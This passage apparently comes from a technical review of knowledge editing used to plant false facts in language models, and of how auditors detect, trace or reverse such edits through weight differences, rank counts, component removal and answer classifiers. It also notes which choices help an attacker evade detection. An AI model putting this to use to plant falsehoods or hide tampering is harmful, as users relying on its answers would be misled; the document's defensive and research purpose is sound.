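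When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, most steeply after about 5,000 edits. From that point, the model's ability to tell requests it should refuse from harmless ones also declined sharply. GPT-J degraded less, but it was less capable to begin with.

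The efficacy scores from the same study are stranger. These are the percentages of planted facts that passed the probability test:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models appear to perform at chance level after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J has almost fully recovered by 10,000. The published margins of error are consistent with each score covering all the edits made up to that point. If so, GPT-J must have passed at least 95 per cent of its first 5,000 edits when tested at 10,000, up from 48 per cent when tested at 5,000. Further editing is unlikely to restore thousands of lost facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. An artefact seems more likely, in which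 case the collapse at 5,000 may also be one. Llama3-8B's decline on the general benchmarks is better evidence of a limit on edits, because it appears in several tests and continues as edits accumulate.

A potentially worse problem appeared at only 2,000 edits. All three models that Fang and colleagues had used chose the planted answer about 99 per cent of the time but wrote incoherent text. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text at the same number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the trouble to a text-generation function in the published code. Replacing it seemed to fix the problem in the unedited models but not in the edited ones, and they could not establish whether another fault in the code or the editing itself was responsible. If the editing is the cause, AlphaEdit's practical ceiling is below 2,000 edits, even though the edited models do well on probability tests.

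The number of edits a model can absorb also varies between model families. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B had an efficacy of 99.8 per cent and had lost only four points of locality. Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two other small models, had efficacy below 50 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' design is the cause. Phi-3 merges some matrices that other models keep separate. Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward network's output after the edited matrix has produced it, and the editing formula doesn't account for this rescaling.

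*BetaEdit* (2026), which presents another projection method for sequential editing, adds to the doubts about AlphaEdit. In some of its tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit's scores fell to zero while the new method kept working.

### Methods that claim more

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues used the analysis of norm growth to develop a method called ENCORE. It stops optimizing each new fact early, to avoid overfitting, and restrains the growth of the matrix. They report 10,000 sequential edits with no loss of performance on general tasks. On Llama3-8B, ENCORE was also 61 per cent faster than MEMIT and 64 per cent faster than AlphaEdit. The reported result covers general ability, which is what limited AlphaEdit in Suresh and Hariharan's longer run, but it doesn't establish how many neighbouring facts the model retains.

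*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that, contrary to most of the earlier evidence, early edits can make later ones more stable in several recent methods that share a step called lifelong normalization. Its theoretical analysis attributes this to updates that get increasingly close to right angles with one another while their norms stay steady. The combined norm of updates at right angles grows slowly, with the square root of their number, as in the more favourable case of the leak calculation.

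Another way around the limit is to store new facts outside the crowded matrix. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes them to a conditional memory, a component that the model draws on only for particular inputs. The paper reports a test of 5,000 edits, made in batches of 100, with all earlier edits retested along the way. Efficacy remained high on CounterFact and zsRE, and the model largely kept its unrelated knowledge. The result provides little evidence about how many edits an ordinary feed-forward matrix can hold, and an attacker could use the method only on a model that has such a memory or whose users would accept an added one.

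*EvoEdit* (2025) comes closest to testing what a user would see. Its edits are free text instead of triples, and the model has to write out its answers. The researchers made 500 edits in steps of 50, asked the model all the questions from earlier steps, and scored each answer by how many words and phrases it shared with the correct one. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both deteriorated markedly within the 500 edits.

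That is far below the 3,000 edits at which AlphaEdit still looked sound in the language tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because free text puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage and word overlap can penalize a correct answer for its phrasing. Still, a test that requires the model to produce the planted information is closer to an attacker's purpose than one that compares two probabilities.

### Thousands of edits in the input

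In-context editing has a ceiling as well, but of another kind. Mao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 increasing numbers of false facts and asked it questions that take several steps to answer. These are the percentages of final answers that followed from the planted facts:

| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 28.9 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| MeLLo | 47.8 | 45.2 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
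| DeepEdit | 59.7 | 55.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 |
| PokeMQA | 70.1 | 62.9 | 55.2 | 46.0 |

The best method, PokeMQA, lost about a third of its accuracy, and IKE lost more than half. The researchers counted edited questions, some of which may involve more than one false fact, so the number of planted facts could be higher than the numbers in the column headings.

Mao and colleagues supplied all these edits in context and did not change DeepSeek-R1's weights, so the test does not measure how many edits a model's weights can absorb. Removing the false facts from the input would have fully restored the model's performance. Accuracy probably fell because the right planted facts are harder to find and combine when there are thousands to choose from. With PokeMQA, accuracy was already down by seven points at 100 edits, so an attacker who controls only the input also has a reason to keep the list of edits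 short.

### Edit counts and measured damage

The last column of the table below shows whether the model had to write its own answers about the planted facts. A "no" means the result comes from probability comparisons or general benchmarks, which can't show how well the planted facts would hold up in ordinary use.

| Method and model | Edits | Measured damage | Free-form answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
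| ROME, GPT-J (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | Collapse with 85 particular facts | No |
| ROME, Llama2-7b (Yang and colleagues) | 107 normal facts, one at a time | Almost none on general tasks | No |
| ROME, GPT-J (Gupta and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000, one at a time | Gradual forgetting, then collapse | No |
| MEMIT, GPT-J (Gupta and colleagues) | About 1,400, one at a time | Gradual forgetting, then collapse | No |
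| MEMIT, GPT-J (Meng and colleagues) | 10,000 in one batch | Locality down from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent | No |
| r-ROME, GPT-J (Gupta and colleagues) | 5,000, one at a time | Locality of 59.5 per cent, against 80.6 for separate edits | No |
| AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B (Fang and colleagues) | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Locality down from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent; language tasks unharmed up to 3,000 edits | No |
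| AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B (Suresh and Hariharan) | 10,000 in sequence | MMLU down from about 0.6 to 0.1; incoherent text at 2,000 edits, cause unresolved | No, apart from the check on text quality |
| ENCORE (Gupta and colleagues) | 10,000 in sequence | None on general tasks, according to its developers | No |
| EngramEdit (*EngramEdit*) | 5,000 in batches of 100 | Efficacy still high; unrelated knowledge largely intact | No |
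| MEMIT and AlphaEdit (*EvoEdit*) | 500 in steps of 50 | Marked loss of earlier edits | Yes, scored by word overlap |
| PokeMQA, DeepSeek-R1 (Mao and colleagues) | 3,000 in the input | Multi-step accuracy down from 70.1 to 46.0 per cent; weights unchanged | Yes, but only for in-context edits |

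## Can the edits be found in the weights?

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original model can detect any change to its weights, even a single edit, and can usually work out which subjects the edits concern. With only the edited weights, the auditor can recover or undo many edits, but how well this works depends heavily on the editing method and the model. The hardest case is a model that someone has both fine-tuned and edited, and the closest tests of it involve backdoors rather than planted facts.

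Youssef and colleagues consider it better to look for edits in the weights than in the model's behaviour. Methods that examine answers or hidden states have to keep monitoring the model while people use it. Analysing the weights could show whether anyone has edited the model and which facts they changed.

### Subtracting the reference weights

A hash check shows only that a file has changed. The auditor can find where the changes are and how large they are by subtracting the reference weights from those of the suspect copy. A ROME edit changes one matrix, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually change about five feed-forward matrices in neighbouring layers. Fine-tuning normally changes far more of the model, so a difference confined to a few feed-forward matrices is a strong sign of a locate-then-edit method.

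Sun and colleagues showed that comparing a model's weights before and after an edit can also reveal the edit's subject. Their main concern was privacy. If a company edited a model to remove someone's phone number, an outsider who compared the two versions could learn whose number it was. The same method can identify the subjects of malicious edits, and Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators and outside auditors use it to check what an update changed.

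### What the rank of the difference counts

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A ROME update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of the same row and its rank is 1.

For a batch of N edits, MEMIT's update is RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹. The last factor is an invertible matrix, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank, so only RKᵀ matters. It is the sum of N products,

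r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + … + r_N k_Nᵀ

where each r is a missing correction and each k is a subject's key. Each product adds at most one new direction, so the rank is at most N. It is exactly N if no key is a combination of the other keys and no correction is a combination of the other corrections. Sun and colleagues consider this almost certain in practice, because the vectors have thousands of entries and a random vector is very unlikely to be a combination of a few others. They prove a similar result for AlphaEdit.

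The toy memory from earlier, W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], shows the count at work. The first edit changed the output for the Eiffel Tower's key, (1, 0), from (2, 0) to (0, 2). An auditor who subtracts the original matrix gets

[[−2, 0], [2, 0]]

Both rows are multiples of (1, 0), so the rank is 1. Suppose the attacker also edits a subject with the key (0, 1), changing its output from (0, 1) to (3, 0). This adds [[0, 3], [0, −1]], and the total difference becomes

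[[−2, 3], [2, −1]]

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, one for each edit.

A third edit can't raise the rank to 3, because in two dimensions every further row is a combination of these two. A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For the matrices that these methods edit in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, the limit is 4,096.

The count can also be too low because the rank is closer to the number of edited subjects than to the number of edited facts. A key depends only on the subject's name and the words before it. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" therefore give the same key, and edits made with these two sentences add only one direction in total. An attacker who supports one lie with separate edits for the city, the country and the river could leave a difference of rank 1.

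Rounding also adds a little noise in every direction, because model files store numbers with limited precision. An auditor would have to count only the directions that stand clearly above the noise, and might miss some weak edits.

### From the difference to the subjects

In the toy example with one edit, the rows of the difference point along the Eiffel Tower's key. An auditor can compute the keys of many candidate subjects and check which ones point the same way. Each key's score is the share of its length that lies in the directions found in the difference. The Eiffel Tower's key, (1, 0), scores 1, the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6, and the key (0, 1) scores 0.

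In a real update, the factor C⁻¹ distorts the rows, so Sun and colleagues first multiply the difference by C. For ROME, this gives

ΔW C = (v\* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and every row is now a multiple of the key itself. For MEMIT, rearranging the formula gives

ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ

so every row is a combination of the edited subjects' keys. AlphaEdit's projection removes part of each key for good, and the auditor has to apply the same projection to the candidates before comparing them.

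The auditor doesn't need to know the sentence the attacker used. Sun and colleagues found that a subject's key changes little from one sentence to another, so they computed every candidate's key with one stock phrase, "The mother tongue of {} is". Four other phrases worked about as well.

They tested the method with candidate lists drawn from the first 2,000 entries of CounterFact or zsRE. For a batch of N edits, they took the N subjects with the highest scores and counted how many of the edited subjects were among them. The table gives this recall, in per cent, for MEMIT edits from CounterFact:

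| Model | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 93 | 94 |

The results for AlphaEdit were within a point of these. Sun and colleagues reported recall of over 99 per cent for Llama3-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they ranked subjects by how much the two models' output probabilities differed. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, that method found 96 per cent of the subjects of 10 MEMIT edits but only 68 per cent of the subjects of 100. As the number of edits grows, their effects become hard to separate in the outputs much sooner than in the weights.

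Recall was 100 per cent on all three models for single ROME edits. There were only five runs for each model and dataset, with one edit in each run, which is enough to show that the method works on ROME edits but too few to estimate how often it fails.

The detection method assumes that the auditor has both sets of weights, knows the editing method and its settings, has the matrix C, and has a candidate list that includes the edited subject. C is easy to estimate, since 100 text samples worked nearly as well as the usual 100,000, even when the text came from a different source. When Sun and colleagues extended the candidate list to 10 million names, recall fell by at most three percentage points. But the detection method can't name an edited subject that isn't on the list. They also did not test an auditor who has to guess the editing method.

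Once the auditor has a subject, they still have to find out what the attacker changed about it. Sun and colleagues put each subject into 1,000 sentence patterns, such as "{} was created in", and looked for those where the edited model was far more certain of the next word than the original model. After 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct pattern was among the top 20 for at least 94 per cent of subjects, and came first for about half. The auditor can then let the edited model complete the sentence to see the planted answer. Edits from zsRE, which are written as questions, were harder to identify. On Qwen2.5, the correct pattern was among the top 20 only 55 per cent of the time.

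Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can obscure the trace that identifies the subjects.

### Recovering the planted answer from the edited weights

Sometimes the auditor has no reference weights, for instance because the publisher never released the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method for recovering the planted object without them. The researchers made single ROME edits from CounterFact, each on a fresh copy of the model, and kept the successful ones. They then trained a decoder on 600 of the edited matrices, covering 20 relations.

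The decoder is the model itself with one layer retrained. For each training example, the researchers inserted one of the edited matrices, gave the model the same five meaningless tokens as input, and adjusted the other weights in a single layer to make the planted object the most probable output. Since the input never changed, only the edited matrix could indicate which object was right. They tested the result on 300 new edits with the same relations and on 330 edits with 11 relations that the training had not included. The table gives the share of planted objects that the decoder named correctly, in per cent:

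| Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The results for r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, were at most about three points lower. The researchers attribute the high accuracy to overfitting, in which ROME makes the planted answer so probable that it dominates the edited matrix.

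However, the 600 training matrices were all edits of the original matrix, which the auditor supposedly doesn't have. An auditor who had it could just subtract it from the suspect copy. Without it, the auditor would have to train a decoder on further edits of the suspect model, or get one from someone who had access to the original. The experiment doesn't show how well training on further edits would work.

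The decoder also depends on the editing method. With versions trained for other methods, the researchers recovered more than 99 per cent of the objects planted with MEND. They recovered 91 per cent of those planted with MEMIT on Qwen2.5 and 66 per cent on Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit, they recovered less than 3 per cent on both models tested, probably because AlphaEdit makes the planted answer less dominant.

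A second classifier predicted the edited relation, such as "born in" or "located in", from a compressed version of the edited matrix. With two possible relations, it was right at least 92 per cent of the time on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. With 30 possible relations, accuracy fell to 65 per cent on GPT2-XL and 27 per cent on Llama 3, still well above the less than 4 per cent expected from random guessing.

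An auditor would want to know whether a model has been edited before trying to decode the edit. In the two GPT models, a ROME edit pushes most of the edited matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes them much more alike. For one relation, the average similarity between rows in GPT2-XL rose more than 175-fold, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, the edit pushes about half the rows one way and half the other, so the average similarity barely changes.

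The researchers therefore tried another test, in which they removed the strongest parts of a matrix step by step and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same text. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 continuations with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones, while Llama 3 produced 1.36 and 1.84. Edited weights react differently on average, but an auditor would also need to know how often the test wrongly flags an unedited model.

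### Removing an edit without the original

An auditor who doesn't know what the edit was may still want to restore the model's original answers. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components ordered by size. An edit has to be strong to override what the model has learned, so it should appear among the largest components. The method deletes those and keeps the rest.

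In GPT2-XL, the largest component pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the ROME update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Deleting it alone restored 87 per cent of the original answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several components, and deleting one restored only 5 per cent. The researchers tried removing up to 15 components after each of 310 ROME edits. These are the best results for each model, in per cent:

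| Model | Components removed | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Removing a planted answer was easier than restoring the original one. On Llama 3, roughly one answer in seven matched neither the planted answer nor the original. Some of these were harmless changes of wording, since an answer counted as restored only if the model's next token was the same as before the edit. The failures on Qwen2.5 were more serious. For example, after one edit attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, the repaired model still named Nissan.

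The researchers chose the best number of components by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which an auditor without the original can't do. This limitation is less serious because the scores level off. On Llama 3, any number from 10 to 15 restored between 77 and 80 per cent.

On six tests of general ability, covering language and knowledge, edited Llama 3 models did about as well after the removal of 15 components as before, and their scores varied less. This comparison doesn't show whether the repaired models were as good as the original, because the edits themselves may have done some damage. It also covers only ROME on one model.

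Reversing an edit could harm the model's general ability much more if the edit was made with AlphaEdit. For single AlphaEdit edits on Llama 3, the researchers got their best result by removing 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix, which restored 64 per cent of the original answers. They tested general ability only after removing 15 components, so it is unclear what else the model lost when they removed 2,162.

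Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix where zeroing the weights would undo many different edits. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. On unseen ROME edits, the mask made the original answer more probable than the planted one in 82 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL, 79 per cent on LLaMA-3.2 3B and 68 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. It zeroed 10 to 15 per cent of the matrix's weights.

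The mask partly restored general language ability in GPT-2 XL but reduced it further in LLaMA-3.2. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits had raised LLaMA-3.2's perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it to 12.5. Training the mask required the original model's weights, so an auditor without them would need to get a finished mask from someone else.

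Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. The edited layer produces such a strong signal that later attention layers attend mainly to it and make little use of other routes to the original answer. When they blocked the masked positions during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, provide further evidence that the original facts survive editing. Without changing the edited weights, they trained a short sequence of input vectors that, when placed before each question, steered the model back towards its original answers. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, this restored 80 per cent of the original answers for facts not used in training. A version made of ordinary text, which would work through a normal chat interface,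 restored 49 per cent.

Training the vectors required 1,000 known edits and the original model's answers, but using them afterwards required neither. The same approach also improved factual recall in unedited models, so an answer that changes when someone adds the vectors is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model was edited.

Mao and colleagues are less optimistic and describe changes to the weights as difficult to revert without the original model. That is still true of a complete repair. Restoring 63 or even 80 per cent of the affected answers would not be enough for a model that gives medical advice. An auditor who has the reference weights can restore all the answers by replacing the file.

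### Models that are also fine-tuned

Subtraction is most useful when the suspect copy should be identical to the reference. If the publisher has both fine-tuned and edited the model, as in the earlier example of the news-summarizing model, the difference from the base model is

D = F + E

where F is the change from fine-tuning and E the change from editing. The auditor can compute D but not its two parts. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so D usually has the highest possible rank with or without an edit, and the count is useless.

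Low-rank fine-tuning, which is widely used and takes less compute, leaves an auditor more evidence. It limits the change in each matrix to a chosen rank, for example 16. A single independent edit would raise the rank of the difference in the edited matrix to 17. But this would reveal the edit only if the auditor knew the true rank of the fine-tuning, which normally comes from the publisher.

The overall size of the change is no better guide to whether a model has been edited. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compares the internal vectors of models that were edited, fine-tuned or both, using two sets of 40 prompts, one of them about the edited facts. In every layer, fine-tuning changed the vectors much more than editing did. The vectors of models that were both edited and fine-tuned changed about as much as those of models that were only fine-tuned. These measurements are of vectors,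 not weights, but they suggest that a fine-tuned model with an edit looks much like one without.

An edit might still stand out because it concentrates its effect in one direction of a few matrices. If that direction is stronger than anything in the fine-tuning, singular value decomposition of D should rank it near the top. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan tested a similar idea on backdoors. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of fine-tuned models, took the strongest directions in the differences, and checked how strongly different prompts activated them. In one model, a single direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts that contained the backdoor's trigger from prompts that didn't.

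*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged 56 to 100 per cent of backdoor prompts with at most 1 per cent false alarms. The method can detect only behaviour that occurs in the prompts used to calibrate it. To catch an edit about the Eiffel Tower, an auditor would probably need to include a question about the Eiffel Tower in those prompts.

Two later papers describe ways to read the difference more directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) identifies the words that the strongest output directions in each layer make the model more likely to produce. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* works from the input side to find the words that set off a backdoor, and compares the suspect model with clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. In a ROME update, the column encodes the planted answer and the row encodes the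 subject, so in principle the first technique might find "Rome" and the second "Eiffel Tower".

Backdoors are probably easier to find than planted facts. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model usually repeats it in many examples, so it can account for much of the difference between the model's weights and the base model's. A single false fact may be a tiny part of a large and otherwise legitimate change.

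Even for backdoors, the results don't justify declaring a model clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that combines weight differences with other evidence, in a study of 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. The results supported using the scanner only to choose which models to examine more closely.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which frontier language models inspected the weights of small models as plain text, without running them. In all 10 runs, Astra, one of the frontier models, flagged a model that had been poisoned during its original training. It flagged a model poisoned by later fine-tuning, which made small changes across all the weights, in only 7 runs. Its reasoning in those cases was mostly wrong, since it usually concluded that the model had been trained to stop writing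 early. None of the frontier models identified the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The methods that need only the edited weights don't clearly solve the problem either. The decoder and the component-removal method were developed on models that had been edited but not fine-tuned. In a fine-tuned model, the largest components might include some of what the model learned from fine-tuning, and removing them could make it worse at its intended task.

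### How the number of edits affects detection

Subtracting the reference weights from those of an otherwise unchanged model reveals one edit as surely as a thousand, so an attacker can't avoid detection by making fewer edits. The number of edits matters more for identifying their subjects. Sun and colleagues made up to ten successive batches of 100 edits and examined the combined difference in weights. After 1,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, they still recovered 95 to 98 per cent of the subjects, depending on the model.

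This is less impressive than similar recall after 100 edits. If the researchers kept their usual list of about 2,000 candidates, picking 1,000 of them at random would have found half of the edited subjects, compared with 5 per cent when picking 100.

Edited subjects should become harder to identify as the edits fill the available directions. The keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries. A random vector of that length would score about 0.08 against the directions left by 100 edits, 0.26 against those left by 1,000, and 0.53 against those left by 4,096. Real keys resemble one another more than random vectors do, so unedited subjects would probably score even higher and be harder to distinguish from edited ones. The rank also stops rising beyond 4,096 edits, so an auditor who examined GPT-J after a batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits would count at most 4,096 edits in any one matrix.

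Without reference weights, the number of edits made less difference to reversal than the choice of model. The table gives the best share of original answers restored by removing the largest components, in per cent, as reported in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*:

| Method and model | 1 edit | 1,000 edits in one batch | 1,000 edits in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 47 | 49 |
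| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75 | 67 | not tested |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64 | 63 | 62 |

MEMIT edits were somewhat harder to reverse when many were made at once, while the results for AlphaEdit hardly changed. The best repair for MEMIT on Qwen2.5 also became much more drastic, removing 1,065 components after a batch of 1,000 edits, compared with 33 after a single edit. There are no comparable results for the decoder for planted answers, because the researchers trained and tested it on models with one edit each. If a matrix held a thousand planted answers, the decoder would have no single correct output.

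If a model has been fine-tuned, making only a few edits probably helps an attacker avoid detection. One edit adds a single direction to the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, which may already have thousands. An auditor who has only the base model for comparison may be unable to distinguish the edit from the rest of the fine-tuning. A thousand edits would add a thousand directions to the same few matrices, and their combined effect might stand out against the other layers.

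## Can the edits be found by questioning the model?

An auditor can look for planted facts by asking the model questions, without examining its weights. This finds a planted fact reliably only if one of the questions is about it. General benchmarks almost never include such a question, so they miss attacks of a few edits. Classifiers that analyse how a model produces each answer can recognize many edited facts, especially ones planted with ROME, but they flag too many genuine facts to be practical for searching everything a model knows. Questioning is still useful for closed models, models that have been both fine-tuned and edited, and in-context edits, where weight comparisons fail.

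### Why general benchmarks miss a few edits

A general benchmark is a fixed list of questions, scored by the share that the model answers correctly. On a list of 3,000 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.03 percentage points. An edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower usually wouldn't change the score at all, because the list is unlikely to include a question about it.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after planting a single falsehood with ROME, and averaged the results over five such edits. Mao and colleagues later ran the same four tests on the same model, averaging over five edits made in sequence. The table gives the share of correct answers, in per cent:

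| Test | Chen and colleagues: before | Chen and colleagues: after | Mao and colleagues: before | Mao and colleagues: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.4 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| NaturalQuestions (real search questions) | 35.8 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 83.9 |

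No score fell by more than 1.3 points. BoolQ scores varied between edits with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the drop was not much larger than this normal variation. Both groups conclude that malicious edits are very stealthy.

The second set of results is not fully independent of the first. Mao and colleagues' figures for biased edits exactly match Chen and colleagues'. This may explain why planting a bias with ROME appears to raise the NaturalQuestions score in Mao and colleagues' table from 33.0 to 35.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues' unedited model scored 35.8, so there was probably no real improvement.

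BoolQ is also a weak test of lost knowledge when a model answers without the passages that normally come with the questions, as here. The correct answer is "yes" for about 62 per cent of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored as well as Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Total scores can hide changes, too. Suppose a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly. If an edit spoils 50 of the right answers and happens to correct 40 of the wrong ones, the score falls only from 62 to 61 per cent, although 90 answers have changed. An auditor who kept the original model's answers and compared them one by one with the edited model's would find all 90.

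Chen and colleagues also used ROME to correct the model's mistakes, and its BoolQ score fell slightly further, to 59.9 per cent. They take this as evidence that users would struggle to tell malicious edits from honest ones. That is true if users look only at benchmark scores, but it would be hard to infer an editor's intent from a score in any case.

### A locality test gives the opposite impression

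Mao and colleagues report a locality score of 41.7 per cent for ROME on the same model, which seems hard to reconcile with a drop of about one point on BoolQ. If ROME had changed 58 per cent of all the model's outputs, the other benchmark scores would almost certainly have fallen sharply.

Both results can be right if the locality questions were much closer to the edits than the benchmark questions were. Mao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the locality questions. But most of their single-step falsehoods come from RippleEdits, a test set for studying how an edit affects related facts, so many of the questions may have been about the edited subjects or closely related ones. The scoring might also have counted a change of wording as a changed answer. Their published formula doesn't show whether it did, and it presumably contains a misprint. As written, it includes only questions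 that the edited model already answers as required, so every method would score 100 per cent.

Other tests found much less damage. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues made single ROME edits to GPT-J and measured locality on CounterFact. Locality was 79.4 per cent after editing, compared with 81.0 per cent for the unedited model. The large gap between 79.4 and 41.7 per cent could come from the model, the questions or the scoring, so neither figure is a safe estimate of the damage a typical edit does.

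The benchmark results therefore show only that a few edits can go undetected in general tests. Someone who asked about the edited subjects might still find them, but a defender doesn't know which subjects the attacker chose.

A planted bias may be easier to notice than a planted fact. Chen and colleagues found that planting a single biased sentence could make Llama3-8b give more biased answers on unrelated topics. They measured this with BBQ, an existing set of questions about bias, so a defender could run the same test without knowing which sentence the attacker had planted. Their claim that biased edits are highly stealthy therefore holds only for the four general benchmarks.

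### Detecting edits one fact at a time

An auditor can examine how the model arrives at an answer as well as whether the answer is right. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tests this idea with a classifier that labels the model's answer to a question as coming from the original training or from a later edit.

The classifier takes as input the model's hidden state, meaning its internal vector in the last layer at the end of the question, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The researchers always used a reworded question, since an auditor wouldn't know the sentence the attacker had used for the edit.

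The researchers made 1,000 edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with each of several methods. They made the ROME edits one at a time, each on a fresh model, and the MEMIT edits in one batch. They kept the edits that also worked when the question was reworded, and trained the classifier on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. As a check, they trained another classifier on the same facts using the unedited model. It did no better than guessing, so the main classifier must have been detecting an effect of the edits rather than a difference between the two lists of facts.

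That effect is mostly the unusually high probability that an edit gives to the planted answer. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged facts that are edited, with recall, the share of edited facts that it flags. For ROME, F1 was between 91 and 98 per cent, depending on the model and dataset, and for MEMIT it was between 74 and 89 per cent. Edits made with the meta-learning methods MEND and MALMEN were harder to recognize. The lowest score was 54 per cent, for MEND on GPT-2 XL, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

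An auditor may be able to detect edits from the model's output probabilities, without access to its hidden states. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the probabilities alone gave an F1 of 89 or 96 per cent, depending on the dataset, and the ten highest worked about as well as the top 1,000. Some companies provide these probabilities for their closed models. A survey in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 highest probabilities for each token and Grok the top eight, while Claude returned none.

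The classifier also worked on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained it on edited copies of GPT-J, then applied it to edited copies of GPT-JT, a version of GPT-J that another group had fine-tuned to follow instructions. F1 was 91 to 93 per cent for ROME and 79 per cent for MEMIT. An auditor could therefore download the base model, plant some harmless falsehoods in it, train the classifier on those edits, and use it to check a fine-tuned version. The experiment didn't include models that were fine-tuned after being edited.

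The scores fell when the edited and unedited facts had the same answers. For example, the classifier might have to distinguish the planted claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" from the true claim "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, F1 dropped from 89 to 71 per cent on zsRE and from 78 to 73 per cent on CounterFact. So in the main experiment, the classifier may have learned to recognize some of the planted answers as well as the signs of editing.

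### What the false alarms would mean in an audit

Half of the facts in these test sets were edited, whereas a real model would contain perhaps a hundred planted facts among a million genuine ones. At that ratio, even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

The published precision and recall are enough to work out the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, it is

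recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For ROME edits to GPT-J from zsRE, precision was 98.6 per cent and recall 97.4, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of the unedited facts. The table applies the rates for GPT-J to an imaginary audit of a million facts, 100 of them edited:

| Method and dataset | Edited facts found | Unedited facts flagged | False alarms in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
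| ROME, zsRE | 97 of 100 | 1.4% | 14,000 |
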